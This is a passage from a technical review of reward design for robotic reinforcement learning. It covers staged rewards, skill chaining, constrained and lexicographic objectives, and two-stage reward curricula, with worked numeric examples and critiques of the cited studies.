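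Language models may make these machines easier to write. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates them with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, and adds the machines' rewards to a reward for success. Its tests included simulated manipulation tasks, such as placing a nut on a peg, where the agent reached a high success rate with careful tuning.

### Staged rewards for picking and placing

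*Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (He, Romero-Cano and colleagues, 2026) uses a staged reward for a simulated arm that picks up an object and takes it to a target. An approach term subtracts the distance between gripper and object. A grasp term becomes active once the gripper has closed firmly on the object, and a transport term rewards progress towards the target without collisions. The researchers set the weights by hand to balance the sizes of the terms, and the weights stay fixed. The approach term doesn't need to switch off, because the distance stays close to zero while the gripper holds the object.

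With no obstacle in the way, the arm reached 90% success after about 0.2 million training steps, compared with 0.70–0.75 million for a reward given only for success. With an obstacle, it reached 70% success after 0.55–0.60 million steps instead of about 1 million, but the success rate levelled off at about 80–83% with both rewards. These figures are approximate, read from learning curves averaged over three seeds.

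The staged reward therefore made learning faster but did not consistently improve the final policy, which is what one would expect if it mainly helps the robot explore. But the comparison is between frequent and rare rewards, so it cannot show that dividing the task into phases made the difference. A frequent reward without phases might have helped as much. The runs also differed in that only those with the rare reward used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the object ended up.

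Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, take both the phases and the reward from videos. For each task, a vision-language model, which processes images and text, divides 30 demonstrations into phases. One network then learns to recognise the current phase from a short run of images, and another estimates progress within it. If there are K phases, numbered from 0, and the robot has completed a fraction p of phase k, the reward is

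r = k/K + p/K

and it is 1 when the task succeeds. With three phases, the first pays between 0 and 1/3, the second between 1/3 and 2/3, and the third between 2/3 and 1. All phases automatically share a scale, and moving on to the next phase never lowers the reward.

Yang and colleagues tested this reward on 14 simulated manipulation tasks, with four training runs per task. It led to better results on all 14 than two earlier methods that score images by their similarity to a goal. For three tasks with cubes, they also reported exact success rates for both the learned reward and a handwritten one that had access to the objects' true positions. The learned reward did about as well as the handwritten one at pulling a cube (95.9% against 95.5%) and pushing one (94.3% against 93.1%), but reached only 63.2% at picking one up, against 96.1%. Of the three tasks, only picking up requires a grasp, and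 a camera often shows too little of the gripper to tell whether it is holding anything.

For this reason, the method has an extra network that checks for a stable grasp before the phase can advance. When Yang and colleagues removed the check in two tasks, the reward moved to the next phase too early, when the robot was merely near the object. The robot often went to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

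Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of phases more directly than the back-flip or He's comparison did. On two tasks, opening a window and pressing a button, they trained the robot with one progress estimate for the whole task instead of one per phase, and final success fell. With phases but no estimate of progress within them, learning was slower and less consistent. The phases helped here, though the evidence comes from only two fairly simple tasks. Yang and colleagues warn that the method suits tasks whose phases come in a consistent order.

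A robot can also undo a phase it has completed. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use five demonstrations to learn a program that estimates both the current phase and a potential for reward shaping. They point out that when shaping rewards cancel out, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment receives almost the same total reward as one that never grasped it, which makes it hard for the critic to credit the lift. Their method records milestones so that a late failure does not erase earlier progress. Rewarding each new phase directly would also credit the lift, but a robot might then collect the same bonus repeatedly.

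### Why the best policy for each phase can fail overall

Suppose a robot has to insert one end of a part into a hole, and it can grasp the part by that end in 1 second or by its side in 2 seconds. A policy trained only to grasp quickly will grasp it by the end. The handover state is the position of the robot and objects when one phase ends and the next begins. In this example, no insertion policy can succeed from the handover state because the robot's fingers are in the way.

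The problem arises when the grasping policy's return stops at the phase boundary. If its return includes the rest of the episode, the failed insertion lowers the return for the quick grasp, and the robot can learn to take the extra second.

Toro Icarte and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated robot that had to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. When separate policies learned to reach each point as fast as possible, the robot arrived at full speed, overshot and completed about 6 laps. A single policy trained on the whole task, with the reward machine's state as an input, learned to brake before the turn and completed about 9. In a second task, the robot only had to run through a series of points in one direction. The separate policies did best here because arriving at full speed was a good start to the next phase and each policy received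 a reward long before the final goal.

A single policy can also overlap its phases. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) reports that access to later rewards encourages the robot to move towards the target while it is still lifting the object. A robot that drops objects during training can also learn to go back and grasp them again.

But a single policy may never learn a long task. Lee and colleagues simulated an arm that assembles a table or a chair by attaching four parts. The best single policy completed about a fifth of the work on average, which is less than attaching one part. They therefore trained a policy for each part and ran the policies one after another, a technique called skill chaining.

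When skills are chained, the success of each one depends heavily on the state in which the previous one ends. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) describes chains of three manipulation skills. The skills succeed 79.0% of the time on average when each starts from its usual position. If the failures were independent, about 49% of chains would succeed. In fact, 88.5% were still succeeding after the first skill, 34.3% after the second and 7.6% after the third. Most of the loss therefore comes from the transitions between skills.

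One remedy is to train each policy from the states in which the previous one actually ends. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), the algorithm runs the finished policy many times, saves the full simulator state at each success, and starts each of the next policy's training episodes from one of these states, chosen at random. This works only if the next phase is possible from those states. For example, a robot can't learn to insert a part if its hand is closed around the end that has to go in.

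The range of states can also grow along the chain. Lee and colleagues describe each policy by its initiation set, the states from which it succeeds, and its termination set, the states in which its successful runs end. Each policy's termination set has to lie inside the next policy's initiation set. If a policy learns to start from more varied positions, it may also finish in more varied ones, for example with loose parts scattered over the table, so the next policy has even more to learn.

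Their solution is to reward each policy for ending in a state from which the next is likely to succeed. For each policy, a separate network learns to tell the states where that policy started and went on to succeed apart from the states where the previous policy ended. When the previous policy completes its part, it earns an extra reward, which is larger the more its end state resembles those successful starting states. Compared with an earlier method that only trains each policy on the previous one's end states, the rate of full assembly rose from 59% to 87% for the table and from 0% to 56% for the chair. On the chair, the earlier method learned to attach the first three parts but not the last.

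These results come from five seeds in simulation, and the arm learned partly from 200 demonstrations for each part. It also returned to the same position after attaching each part, so the policies only had to cope with differences in where the furniture was. If the arm had to go straight from grasping to inserting without letting go, the inserting policy would also have to cope with differences in the arm's posture and its grip on the part.

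In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case with a four-fingered hand that has to hold one object while it does something else, such as pressing a button. A grasp that uses every finger may be very stable, but it leaves none free for the button. They trained nine grasping policies, each allowed to use only certain fingers, with a penalty for contact by the others. The policies succeeded about 95% of the time on average and differed little, so grasping success didn't help much in choosing between them. The researchers chose by results in the second task. For each grasping policy, they trained a second policy that started from the end states of the grasp. They kept the best six pairs of policies, trained those further under more varied conditions, kept three, and finally chose one. In simulation, this led to more success in the second task than optimising the grasp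 first.

The reward for a phase may therefore need a term for something that only helps in a later phase, such as keeping a finger free. The condition for moving to the next phase may also need to be stricter. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) proposes testing whether the next skill can start as well as whether the current one has finished. For an assembly robot, "the gripper is holding the part" would become "the gripper is holding the part and the part's end is free".

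A designer can find a bad handover between phases by measuring each phase's success rate twice, once from its usual starting states and once from the states in which the previous phase succeeded. If insertion works 95% of the time in the first test and 40% in the second, more training on the usual starting states is unlikely to help much. The designer should check whether any policy could insert the part from the states where insertion fails. If one could, the insertion policy needs training from those states. Otherwise, the grasp has to change.

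## Choosing which objective wins within a phase

Dividing a task into phases shows where the priorities change, but objectives still conflict within each phase. A hypothetical arm has to carry a part past a clamp, and it can do so at four speeds:

| Speed | Collisions per attempt | Time |
|---|---|---|
| crawling | 0 | 24 s |
| careful | 0.05 | 14 s |
| brisk | 0.15 | 10 s |
| fast | 0.30 | 6 s |

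None of these dominates another, so the designer needs a rule for choosing. The rule can be a fixed exchange rate between collisions and time, a limit on collisions, a strict order or a logical formula. With plausible settings, each rule leads to a different speed.

### A fixed exchange rate

Under a weighted sum with a penalty of 10 per collision and 1 per second, a robot scores better by colliding whenever the collision saves more than ten seconds. Here the fast speed has the lowest total penalty at 9, compared with 11.5 for brisk, 14.5 for careful and 24 for crawling.

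A collision penalty of 10 seconds selects the most reckless option. Brisk becomes the best speed only when the penalty exceeds 26.7 seconds, careful when it exceeds 40, and crawling when it exceeds 200. These thresholds depend on the machine. If a better motor halved all four times, the thresholds would halve too, and a penalty of 30 seconds would select careful instead of brisk.

A weighted sum therefore suits a designer who knows how much a collision costs, for example because a scratched part costs as much as 30 seconds of production. It works much less well for a designer who knows only how many collisions are acceptable. For the geometric reasons described earlier, sometimes no choice of weights selects the desired policy.

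### A limit on collisions

A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable number directly. The robot maximises its return J_r, subject to its expected cost J_c staying at or below a limit d. The usual algorithm combines the two in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Here π is the policy and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a unit of cost. The algorithm trains the policy to increase L, measures the cost and then adjusts the price, with a step size η:

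λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

Suppose the arm loses one point per minute, the limit is 0.05 collisions per attempt and the step size is 2. The multiplier starts at 0, so the arm learns to move fast and has 0.30 collisions per attempt. This is 0.25 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.5. The brisk speed is now best, with 0.15 collisions per attempt, so the multiplier rises by another 0.2 to 0.7. At 0.7, the careful speed is best. It has exactly 0.05 collisions per attempt, so the multiplier stays at 0.7.

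The result is a weighted sum that penalizes a collision as much as 0.7 minutes (42 seconds), a number the designer never had to know. With the better motor, the same procedure would stop at 0.5 minutes and still select the careful speed.

The designer has to choose a limit the robot can meet. If even crawling caused 0.10 collisions, the multiplier would grow by at least 0.1 at every update, and the penalty would eventually outweigh every other objective. A limit of zero has a milder form of this problem, because the cost can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall.

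A limit on an average also permits occasional failures. With a limit of 0.05 collisions per attempt, one attempt in twenty can end in a collision, however severe.

Learners that use multipliers can also miss policies that weighted sums miss. The space trader described earlier needs a success rate of at least 88%. If a learner considers only deterministic policies, it will teleport out and succeed too rarely when the multiplier makes certain success worth slightly less than 90 units of time, and take the slow, certain route when it is worth slightly more. The multiplier would hover around 90, and the learner would keep switching between these two routes instead of settling on the policy that succeeds 90% of the time.

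### A task made only of constraints

Ishihara and colleagues set the ordinary reward to zero and describe the whole task with constraints, an approach they call Constraints as Rewards. Each constraint has a function g whose discounted sum must be at least zero on average. For example, a constraint that keeps the probability of an event below 5% sets g to 0.05 when the event doesn't happen and −0.95 when it does. A constraint can apply throughout an episode or at one particular time step.

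They tested this on Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs that has to stand up from an arbitrary pose. At the last time step, each hip angle and leg extension should be within 0.001 radians or metres of its target, and the body should be level. The robot must not fall, touch the floor with its body or swing a hip faster than 2 radians per second. The constraints don't restrict its pose on the way up, but a common reward for this task penalises the wrong pose at every step.

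The multipliers changed as the robot learned. The weight on falling settled early, because the robot soon learned not to fall. The weight on being level rose until about the middle of training and fell again once the robot had mastered it. (The paper's formulas maximise over the multipliers, which would reward constraints that already hold with ever larger weights. Its algorithm correctly does the opposite.)

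In simulation, the robot stood up when trained with only the pose and falling constraints, but not when trained with any of five handwritten rewards. Ishihara and colleagues do not rule out that another reward could work, and five is a small number to try when the difficulty lies in tuning. The stronger evidence is that the policy trained with all the constraints worked on the real robot without further training. It succeeded from all 19 starting poses they tried, including nine they had chosen to be challenging.

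The constraints still competed with one another. Adding the limit on hip speed reduced the average peak from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, and adding the requirement to be level reduced the final tilt from about 4 degrees to less than 0.1. But the score for the final pose, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.925 with two kinds of constraint to 0.896 with all five. The robot's body also touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero.

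The learning algorithm also mattered. A version of PPO with multipliers failed to learn the task. The algorithm that learned fastest estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. Ishihara and colleagues suggest that this helps because what the critic has to predict keeps changing with the multipliers.

Constraints alone can't express "as fast as possible", as Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge. A designer could require the arm to pass the clamp within 14 seconds, but the arm would then gain nothing by taking 12. They suggest combining constraints with a reward in such cases.

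### A strict order at each instant

In classical robot control, a designer can rank objectives strictly with null-space control. It relies on the fact that many robots have more joints than a task needs, so some joint movements have no effect on the task. If θ₁ is the command for the higher objective and θ₂ the one for the lower, the robot carries out

θ = θ₁ + (I − J⁺J) θ₂

The Jacobian matrix J converts small joint movements into movements in the higher-priority task. J⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which stands in for an inverse when a matrix isn't square, and I is the identity matrix. The bracketed term removes any part of θ₂ that would disturb the higher-priority task.

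Suppose a gripper sits on two stacked sliders, so its position is the sum of theirs. The higher-priority objective is to hold the gripper still, and the lower-priority one is to move the first slider forward by 10 cm. The formula moves the first slider forward by 5 cm and the second back by 5 cm, which keeps the gripper still. With only one slider, any movement would move the gripper, so the formula would not move the slider at all. Silvério, Calinon and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations*, point out that a robot's joints therefore quickly limit how many objectives it can rank this way.

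Another weakness of null-space control is that it applies the formula separately at every instant, without considering where the movement leads. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition*, describe a robot whose goal lies behind a U-shaped obstacle. The robot drives straight towards the goal, into the U, and stops there, because avoiding the obstacle has priority and every route to the goal first leads away from the goal.

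This weakness comes from considering one instant at a time, which a strict order doesn't require. *Efficient Lexicographic Optimization for Prioritized Robot Control and Planning* (Pfeiffer and Kheddar, 2024) applies a strict order to a whole planned movement. The method first minimises the violation of the highest-ranked requirements, then holds that result fixed while it optimises the next level. If the robot can't fully meet a high-ranked requirement, the lower ones can't make the violation worse. The method needs a model of the robot's dynamics, whereas reinforcement learning can work without one.

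### Why a strict order needs slack

If avoiding collisions ranks above saving time, the arm has to move slowly at the clamp. It spends 10 extra seconds to avoid an expected 0.05 collisions, as if avoiding one collision were worth at least 200 seconds. If moving slowly caused one collision in a million attempts and another movement caused none but took an hour, the arm would have to choose the hour-long movement.

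A lower objective can influence the choice only when several options tie for best on the higher one. With continuous movements and estimated values, exact ties hardly ever occur, so the first objective would determine almost every choice. The usual remedy is to count options as tied when they differ by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 collisions, crawling and careful count as tied, so the arm chooses careful because it's faster.

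A limit of 0.05 gives the same answer here, but only because the arm can avoid collisions completely. If the best it could do were 0.10, it could never meet the limit, but the tolerance would allow up to 0.15. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents this as an advantage of ranking, because the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the robot can be.

One of the paper's two kinds of algorithm keeps a critic for each objective. In every state, it discards the actions that fall more than the tolerance τ below the best value for the first objective, then filters the remaining actions by the second objective, and so on. The total loss on the first objective can reach τ/(1 − γ), because the robot can use the tolerance again at every step. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 can lead to a loss of up to 5 points. The proof that the algorithm finds the exact strict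 optimum requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which the designer generally can't know beforehand.

The other algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It finds the best level it can reach on the first objective, then improves the second while keeping the first within τ of that level. It enforces this limit with multipliers like those above, so a strict order becomes a series of constraints whose limits the algorithm measures itself. According to the paper, both algorithms aim for a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety during training.

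### Strict orders for a robot arm

Filtering actions one by one works when there are only a few, but a robot arm can move its joints in infinitely many ways. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to this case. The algorithm first trains a policy and a critic for each objective separately. It allows an action if, for every higher objective, the action's estimated value is within a threshold ε of the best available. It finds allowed actions by sampling from the policies it has already learned, then chooses among them according to the lowest objective.

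This method can escape the trap that stops null-space control because its critics estimate long-term returns, but it needs further training to do so. In a two-dimensional test, the robot combined its separately trained critics and never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside it. The critic for reaching the goal had been trained without obstacles. Rietz and colleagues retrained that critic under the restriction, using only its original training data, and the robot then found its way out and around. Their method was the only one of the six they compared that kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. Some of the others reached the goal faster by cutting through the obstacle.

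They also simulated a Franka Panda arm that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden volume. The arm with the strict order went around the volume even before the extra training, while an arm that added up the two critics' values went through it. This is promising for manipulation, but the test was only in simulation and had only two objectives.

The designer has to choose every threshold by hand, on the scale of the critic's estimates, which might be hard to interpret. Rietz and colleagues recommend looking at the estimates in a few important states and choosing a threshold ε that excludes the actions the designer doesn't want. For the arm at the clamp, one of these states could be just before contact.

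Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid thresholds in *LPPG-RL*. For each objective, their algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to improve that objective fastest. It then removes from the lowest-priority objective's gradient any component that would harm a higher-priority objective. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient for avoiding collisions is (1, 0) and the gradient for speed is (−1, 1). The algorithm changes the parameters in the direction (0, 1), which increases speed and, to a first approximation, leaves collisions unchanged.

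This works without a threshold because it only requires that the higher objective not get worse, not that it stay near its best value. But the guarantee is approximate. At the exact optimum for collisions, their gradient is zero, so it rules out no direction. A step towards more speed can then cause a few collisions, which later updates have to undo. The higher objective can therefore still worsen slightly, by an amount that depends on the step size.

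If the gradients for collisions and speed point in exactly opposite directions, nothing is left after the removal and training stops. Qiu and colleagues therefore pick a random position in the ranking at each update and temporarily ignore every objective below it. Sometimes this leaves only the highest objective, and the policy can improve on it freely. Without this step, a robot with two ranked goals did better on the lower-ranked one.

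In their tests, the full method completed all its objectives, while two earlier lexicographic algorithms did not. However, all the tests involved a point moving around an obstacle on a two-dimensional map, so they provide little evidence about tasks that involve contact or arms with many joints.

### A formula for partial success

Fulfillment Priority Logic combines objectives with operators such as "and" and "or". El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, score each objective from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. They define "and" as a power mean, which for n scores f₁ to f_n is

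M_p = ((f₁^p + … + f_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. "And" uses values of p at or below 0. At p = 0 the power mean is defined as the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. If precision scores 0.9 and speed 0.1, their average is 0.5 but their geometric mean is 0.3. Raising speed by 0.1 would increase the geometric mean to 0.42, while raising precision by 0.1 would increase it to 0.32. The robot therefore gains most by improving whichever objective has the lowest score.

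The designer can rank an objective lower with an offset δ, which replaces its score f with (f + δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.5, a speed score of 0.1 counts as 0.4. A small gain in precision then raises the geometric mean more than an equal gain in speed, until the precision score exceeds the raw speed score by 0.5.

For the arm at the clamp, the safety score could be 1 minus the number of collisions, and the speed score could fall evenly from 1 at zero seconds to 0 at 25 seconds. Without an offset, the geometric mean is highest at the fast speed. With an offset of 0.5 on the speed score, the results for the four speeds, from crawling to fast, are 0.60, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.77, so the brisk speed scores highest.

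El Mabsout and colleagues apply the formula to long-term estimates instead of to the reward at each step. A critic predicts the discounted return for each objective, and multiplying each prediction by 1 − γ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy then learns to increase the formula's value. An error in one estimate can make the policy prioritize the wrong objective, so the training also compares the estimates with returns the robot has received.

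The formula limits how low any one objective's score can be. If two objectives have a combined score y, neither can score below (2(y^p − 1) + 1)^(1/p). With p = −2 and y = 0.9, this minimum is about 0.83. (The paper gives 0.38, which is the correct figure for y = 0.5.) An ordinary average of 0.9 already guarantees at least 0.8, so the formula adds little there. It adds more for mediocre policies, since an ordinary average of 0.5 allows one objective to score 0.

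However, the score for each objective is an average over time. If the arm scores 0 in the 5 steps when it touches the clamp and 1 in the other 95, its safety score is 0.95, ignoring discounting, even if the contact broke the part. The designer has to build the severity of a failure into the score, because the formula can't correct a score that leaves it out.

The method learned quickly on standard simulated benchmarks. A one-legged hopper reached a target reward after 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for the best competing algorithm. With the benchmark's usual reward, the hopper often earned about 1,000 points by standing still, whereas the formula gave this behaviour a score close to zero. The formula also used different terms, such as a separate speed score for each part of the body, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the logic. El Mabsout and colleagues report that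 final performance was lower than with other algorithms, and final performance matters more for a factory robot than fast training.

### Changing the ranking between phases

In the assembly task of Tao and colleagues, avoiding contact ranks first during the approach and last during the installation. Giving the robot one ranking per phase and switching between them is not enough, because a critic estimates the return over the rest of the episode. During the approach, its estimate for contact therefore includes the contact needed for the installation. Under a strict order, the best approach would then be one that never reaches the hole, because no gain in speed or precision could make up for that contact.

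The designer can avoid this by treating contact during the approach and contact during the installation as separate objectives, and doing the same for precision. One fixed order then covers both phases:

1. avoid contact during the approach
2. be precise during the installation
3. be fast
4. be precise during the approach
5. avoid contact during the installation

This keeps Tao and colleagues' ranking within each phase, and it works even with an algorithm that accepts only a fixed order, which Qiu and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. But the designer must now also decide whether a clean approach matters more than a precise installation.

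The same separation helps with weighted sums, where each new objective gets its own weight, and with constraints, where each gets its own limit and multiplier. A single limit on contact for the whole episode would let a robot offset a collision on the way with a gentle installation. Kim and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in the back-flip by setting a cost equal to its limit outside the phase it was meant for.

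A designer using Fulfillment Priority Logic could change the offsets with the phase, though El Mabsout and colleagues leave objectives that change over time to future work. Their formula for a simulated lunar lander shifts priorities to some extent during the task without using phases. Being near the landing pad has no offset, touching down has an offset of 0.1, and saving fuel has an offset of 0.5, so fuel matters little until the lander does reasonably well on the other objectives.

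Rietz and colleagues train a critic for each objective separately, so a designer could easily try a new order by changing only the filters. But the extra training adapts a lower objective's critic to the restrictions above it. If that objective moves to the top, the designer would need its original critic and would have to retrain the critic for the objective it replaced.

A sudden change of ranking can also make the robot jerk. Suppose that, along one axis, the contact-avoidance command is to back away at 2 cm/s and the insertion command is to advance at 10 cm/s. If the ranking swaps between two control steps 10 milliseconds apart, the commanded speed jumps by 12 cm/s. To follow it, the robot would have to accelerate at 12 m/s², faster than a falling object. Silvério and colleagues note that strict hierarchies in classical control are prone to such discontinuities.

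Soft priorities avoid the jump by weighting the commands and changing the weights gradually. If the weight moves from one command to the other over half a second, the acceleration in the example is only 0.24 m/s². But halfway through, the robot advances at 4 cm/s and follows neither command. Silvério and colleagues describe this as the general drawback of soft priorities, which can't guarantee that any one objective is met. The blend should happen where a compromise is harmless, such as in the free space just in front of the hole.

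A learned policy's actions can also jump if its phase input changes abruptly from 0 to 1. But if the reward penalises abrupt movements, the policy can learn to slow down before the boundary because its return includes the steps on both sides, unlike a controller that only considers the current instant.

Silvério and colleagues also show that a designer doesn't always have to write the ranking by hand. In one of their tests, the humanoid robot COMAN had to reach for two targets, one with each arm, that it couldn't reach at the same time. The researchers supplied a list of possible hierarchies, and the robot inferred from a few demonstrations which one the teacher had used. When the demonstrations favoured the left arm, the robot followed the left target and tracked the right one as closely as it could, and vice versa. The method can also learn priorities that vary during a movement, but it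 requires the target of each subtask to be known during the demonstrations.

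## Adding secondary objectives after the task has been learned

A designer who has chosen the right terms and weights can still end up with a robot that does nothing. Suppose a reward gives equal weights of 0.5 to doing the task and moving smoothly, and the robot can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Task | Smoothness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| early, clumsy movement | 0.02 | −0.3 | −0.14 |
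| skilled movement | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.30 |

The reward is correct in that skilled movement scores highest. But the robot has to move clumsily before it can move skilfully, and clumsy movement scores worse than standing still, so the robot learns to stand still. If the reward covered only the task, clumsy movement would score slightly better than standing still, and the robot would have a reason to keep practising.

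Whether standing still is a problem of learning or of the reward depends on the weights. If smoothness has weight w and the task has weight 1 − w, clumsy movement earns more reward than standing still only when w is below about 0.06, while skilled movement earns more up to 0.75. Between these values, the reward is right but hard to learn from. Above 0.75, standing still is the best policy.

Discounting can also turn a local optimum into the best policy overall. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) considers rewarding simulated walkers for saving energy, which makes standing still a local optimum. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still becomes the global optimum.

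### Starting with weaker penalties

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, gradually increased the penalties while training ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Low penalties on joint torque and speed had led to unnatural movements, and high penalties had made the robot stand still. They therefore multiplied every penalty by a factor k, except the terms for the objective itself, such as matching the commanded speed. The factor started at 0.3, and after each training iteration they replaced k with k^0.997. This raises k to about 0.77 after 500 iterations and 0.94 after 1,000. They recommend choosing the starting value by checking whether the robot tends to stand still during the first hundred iterations.

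Simulation software now supports such schedules. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.curriculums* includes a function that changes a reward weight during training, and mujocolab recommends a similar one in its documentation for introducing penalties after a robot has learned basic walking. In MotrixLab's cube-lifting task, the penalties on joint speed and abrupt actions become a thousand times larger at step 10,000. With a schedule based on step counts, the designer has to guess when the robot will have learned the task.

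Leyendecker, Schmitz and colleagues avoided this guess in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control in High-Dexterity Assembly Tasks* (2022) by raising their constraint weights according to how often the robot succeeded.

### The two-stage reward curriculum

Freitag and colleagues developed this idea into a general method and tested its parts. The designer first sorts the reward terms into two groups. The base reward contains whatever helps the robot learn the task, including shaping terms, and the auxiliary reward describes how the robot should behave while doing it. The full reward is

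r = (1 − w) r_base + w r_aux

In the first training stage, w is 0, so the robot learns only the task. In the second, w rises to the designer's target weight.

Freitag and colleagues compared three rules for deciding when to switch:

- The actor-fit rule waits until the critic's estimate of the return for the policy's own actions has stayed above 50 for 20,000 steps.
- The base-reward rule waits until the average base reward over the last 1,000 steps reaches 0.5.
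- The convergence rule waits until the base reward stops improving.

In the benchmark tasks where the base reward can't exceed 1 per step, the first two thresholds are almost equivalent because a steady reward of 0.5 per step gives a discounted return of 50 when the discount factor is 0.99. Both thresholds need adjusting for other tasks, but a designer often doesn't know in advance what score a good policy will reach.

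The convergence rule needs less prior knowledge. It fits a line to the recent, smoothed base rewards, using a regression method that limits the influence of outliers, and triggers the switch when the slope stays below 0.001 for ten steps. Rewards are also flat at the very start, before the robot has learned anything, so the base reward must exceed 1.5 times what a random policy earned in the first 10,000 steps. (This safeguard needs a positive starting reward. If the random policy earned −0.2, the robot could pass the test with −0.25, which is worse.)

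After the switch, w rises linearly over 200,000 steps. With a target of 0.5, w is 0.125 after 50,000 steps. In the invented example, the skilled policy's total falls from 0.9 to 0.30 over this period but stays above the total of 0 for standing still. The robot can now improve its total by moving more smoothly. If it raises its smoothness score from −0.3 to −0.1 without losing any task reward, its total rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

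Changing the reward would normally make the robot's stored experience out of date. Algorithms such as SAC and TD3, which Freitag and colleagues used, keep past movements in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The curriculum avoids the problem by storing the base and auxiliary rewards separately and combining them with the current w whenever it draws a sample. For example, a movement that earned 0.4 on the task and −0.6 on smoothness counts as 0.4 in the first stage, 0.15 when w reaches 0.25, and −0.1 when w reaches 0.5. This relabelling requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from the actions of earlier policies, whereas PPO normally trains only on fresh experience.

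### Results in simulation

Freitag and colleagues compared the curriculum with SAC and TD3 trained on the full reward from the start, using three random seeds. They used 12 tasks from DM Control, a benchmark of simple simulated bodies, and added a penalty for large actions. Four more tasks came from ManiSkill3, a manipulation simulator: picking up a cube, pulling a cube, pulling a cube with a tool and setting a peg upright. These had penalties for jerk, effort and abrupt changes in commands. In the last environment, a mobile robot had to reach a goal while accelerating gently and staying close to a given speed and path.

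| Test | Measure | Full reward from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3, target weight 0.25 | success | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| ManiSkill3, target weight 0.25 | average full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Mobile robot, average over three target weights | success | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| DM Control, target weight 0.5 | average base reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| DM Control, target weight 0.5 | average full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

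Three of the twelve DM Control tasks, spinning an object with a finger and running with two different bodies, account for about nine tenths of the improvement in full reward. In ManiSkill3, pulling a cube with a tool accounts for all of the improvement, because the small gains and losses on the other three tasks cancel out. A robot has to pick up the tool before it can move the cube, so it probably collects many penalties before its first success. This fits Freitag and colleagues' conclusion that the curriculum helps most when a robot could learn the task but the auxiliary terms discourage the necessary exploration.

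The curriculum also made training less sensitive to the choice of weight, up to a point. In ManiSkill3, its success rate declined at a target weight of 0.5 but stayed clearly above that of ordinary training. At 0.75, both success rates were near zero. Since the robots had first practised the task without penalties, this suggests that the full reward no longer made the task worth doing, a problem that changing the learning order can't fix.

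### Which parts of the method matter

When the switch happened mattered little, as long as the first stage was long enough. On five tasks, the three switching rules and fixed switches after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps gave similar results. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse, but still clearly better than using the full reward from the start. In a task with a swimming fish, the actor-fit and base-reward rules never triggered the switch, so the robot never trained on the auxiliary terms. Freitag and colleagues chose the convergence rule because they could use the same settings everywhere.

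Increasing the weight gradually also made little difference. An instant change worked about as well as a linear or curved one over 50,000 to 200,000 steps, though longer transitions did slightly better. Lee warns that abrupt changes can destabilize the critic's targets, which is a good reason for caution, but here the full reward still included the base reward, so the critic didn't have to start from scratch.

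The evidence on reusing experience is mixed. Freitag and colleagues emptied the replay buffer at the switch on two tasks, with two seeds. Training became less stable but ended at a similar level. Resetting the networks also caused only a temporary drop. They call keeping the buffer and the networks vital, which seems too strong for these results. The gradual transition may have hidden some of the effect of emptying the buffer, because the robot refills it while the auxiliary weight is still small.

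An earlier workshop version, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025), gives stronger evidence for keeping the buffer. In its experiments, which switched to the full reward in one step, emptying the buffer made little difference on three simple tasks but substantially reduced the mobile robot's success. On the simple tasks, the harm came from resetting the networks. A designer who already uses an off-policy algorithm might as well keep both the buffer and the networks, since storing one extra number per movement takes almost no memory.

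### When the curriculum lowered the average reward

With both algorithms, the curriculum lowered the average full reward for picking up a cube, pulling a cube and the easier of two tasks in which a finger turns an object. With TD3, it also lowered the average from 0.51 to 0.38 for the swimming fish and from 0.21 to 0.15 for the mobile robot, though these results varied a lot between seeds.

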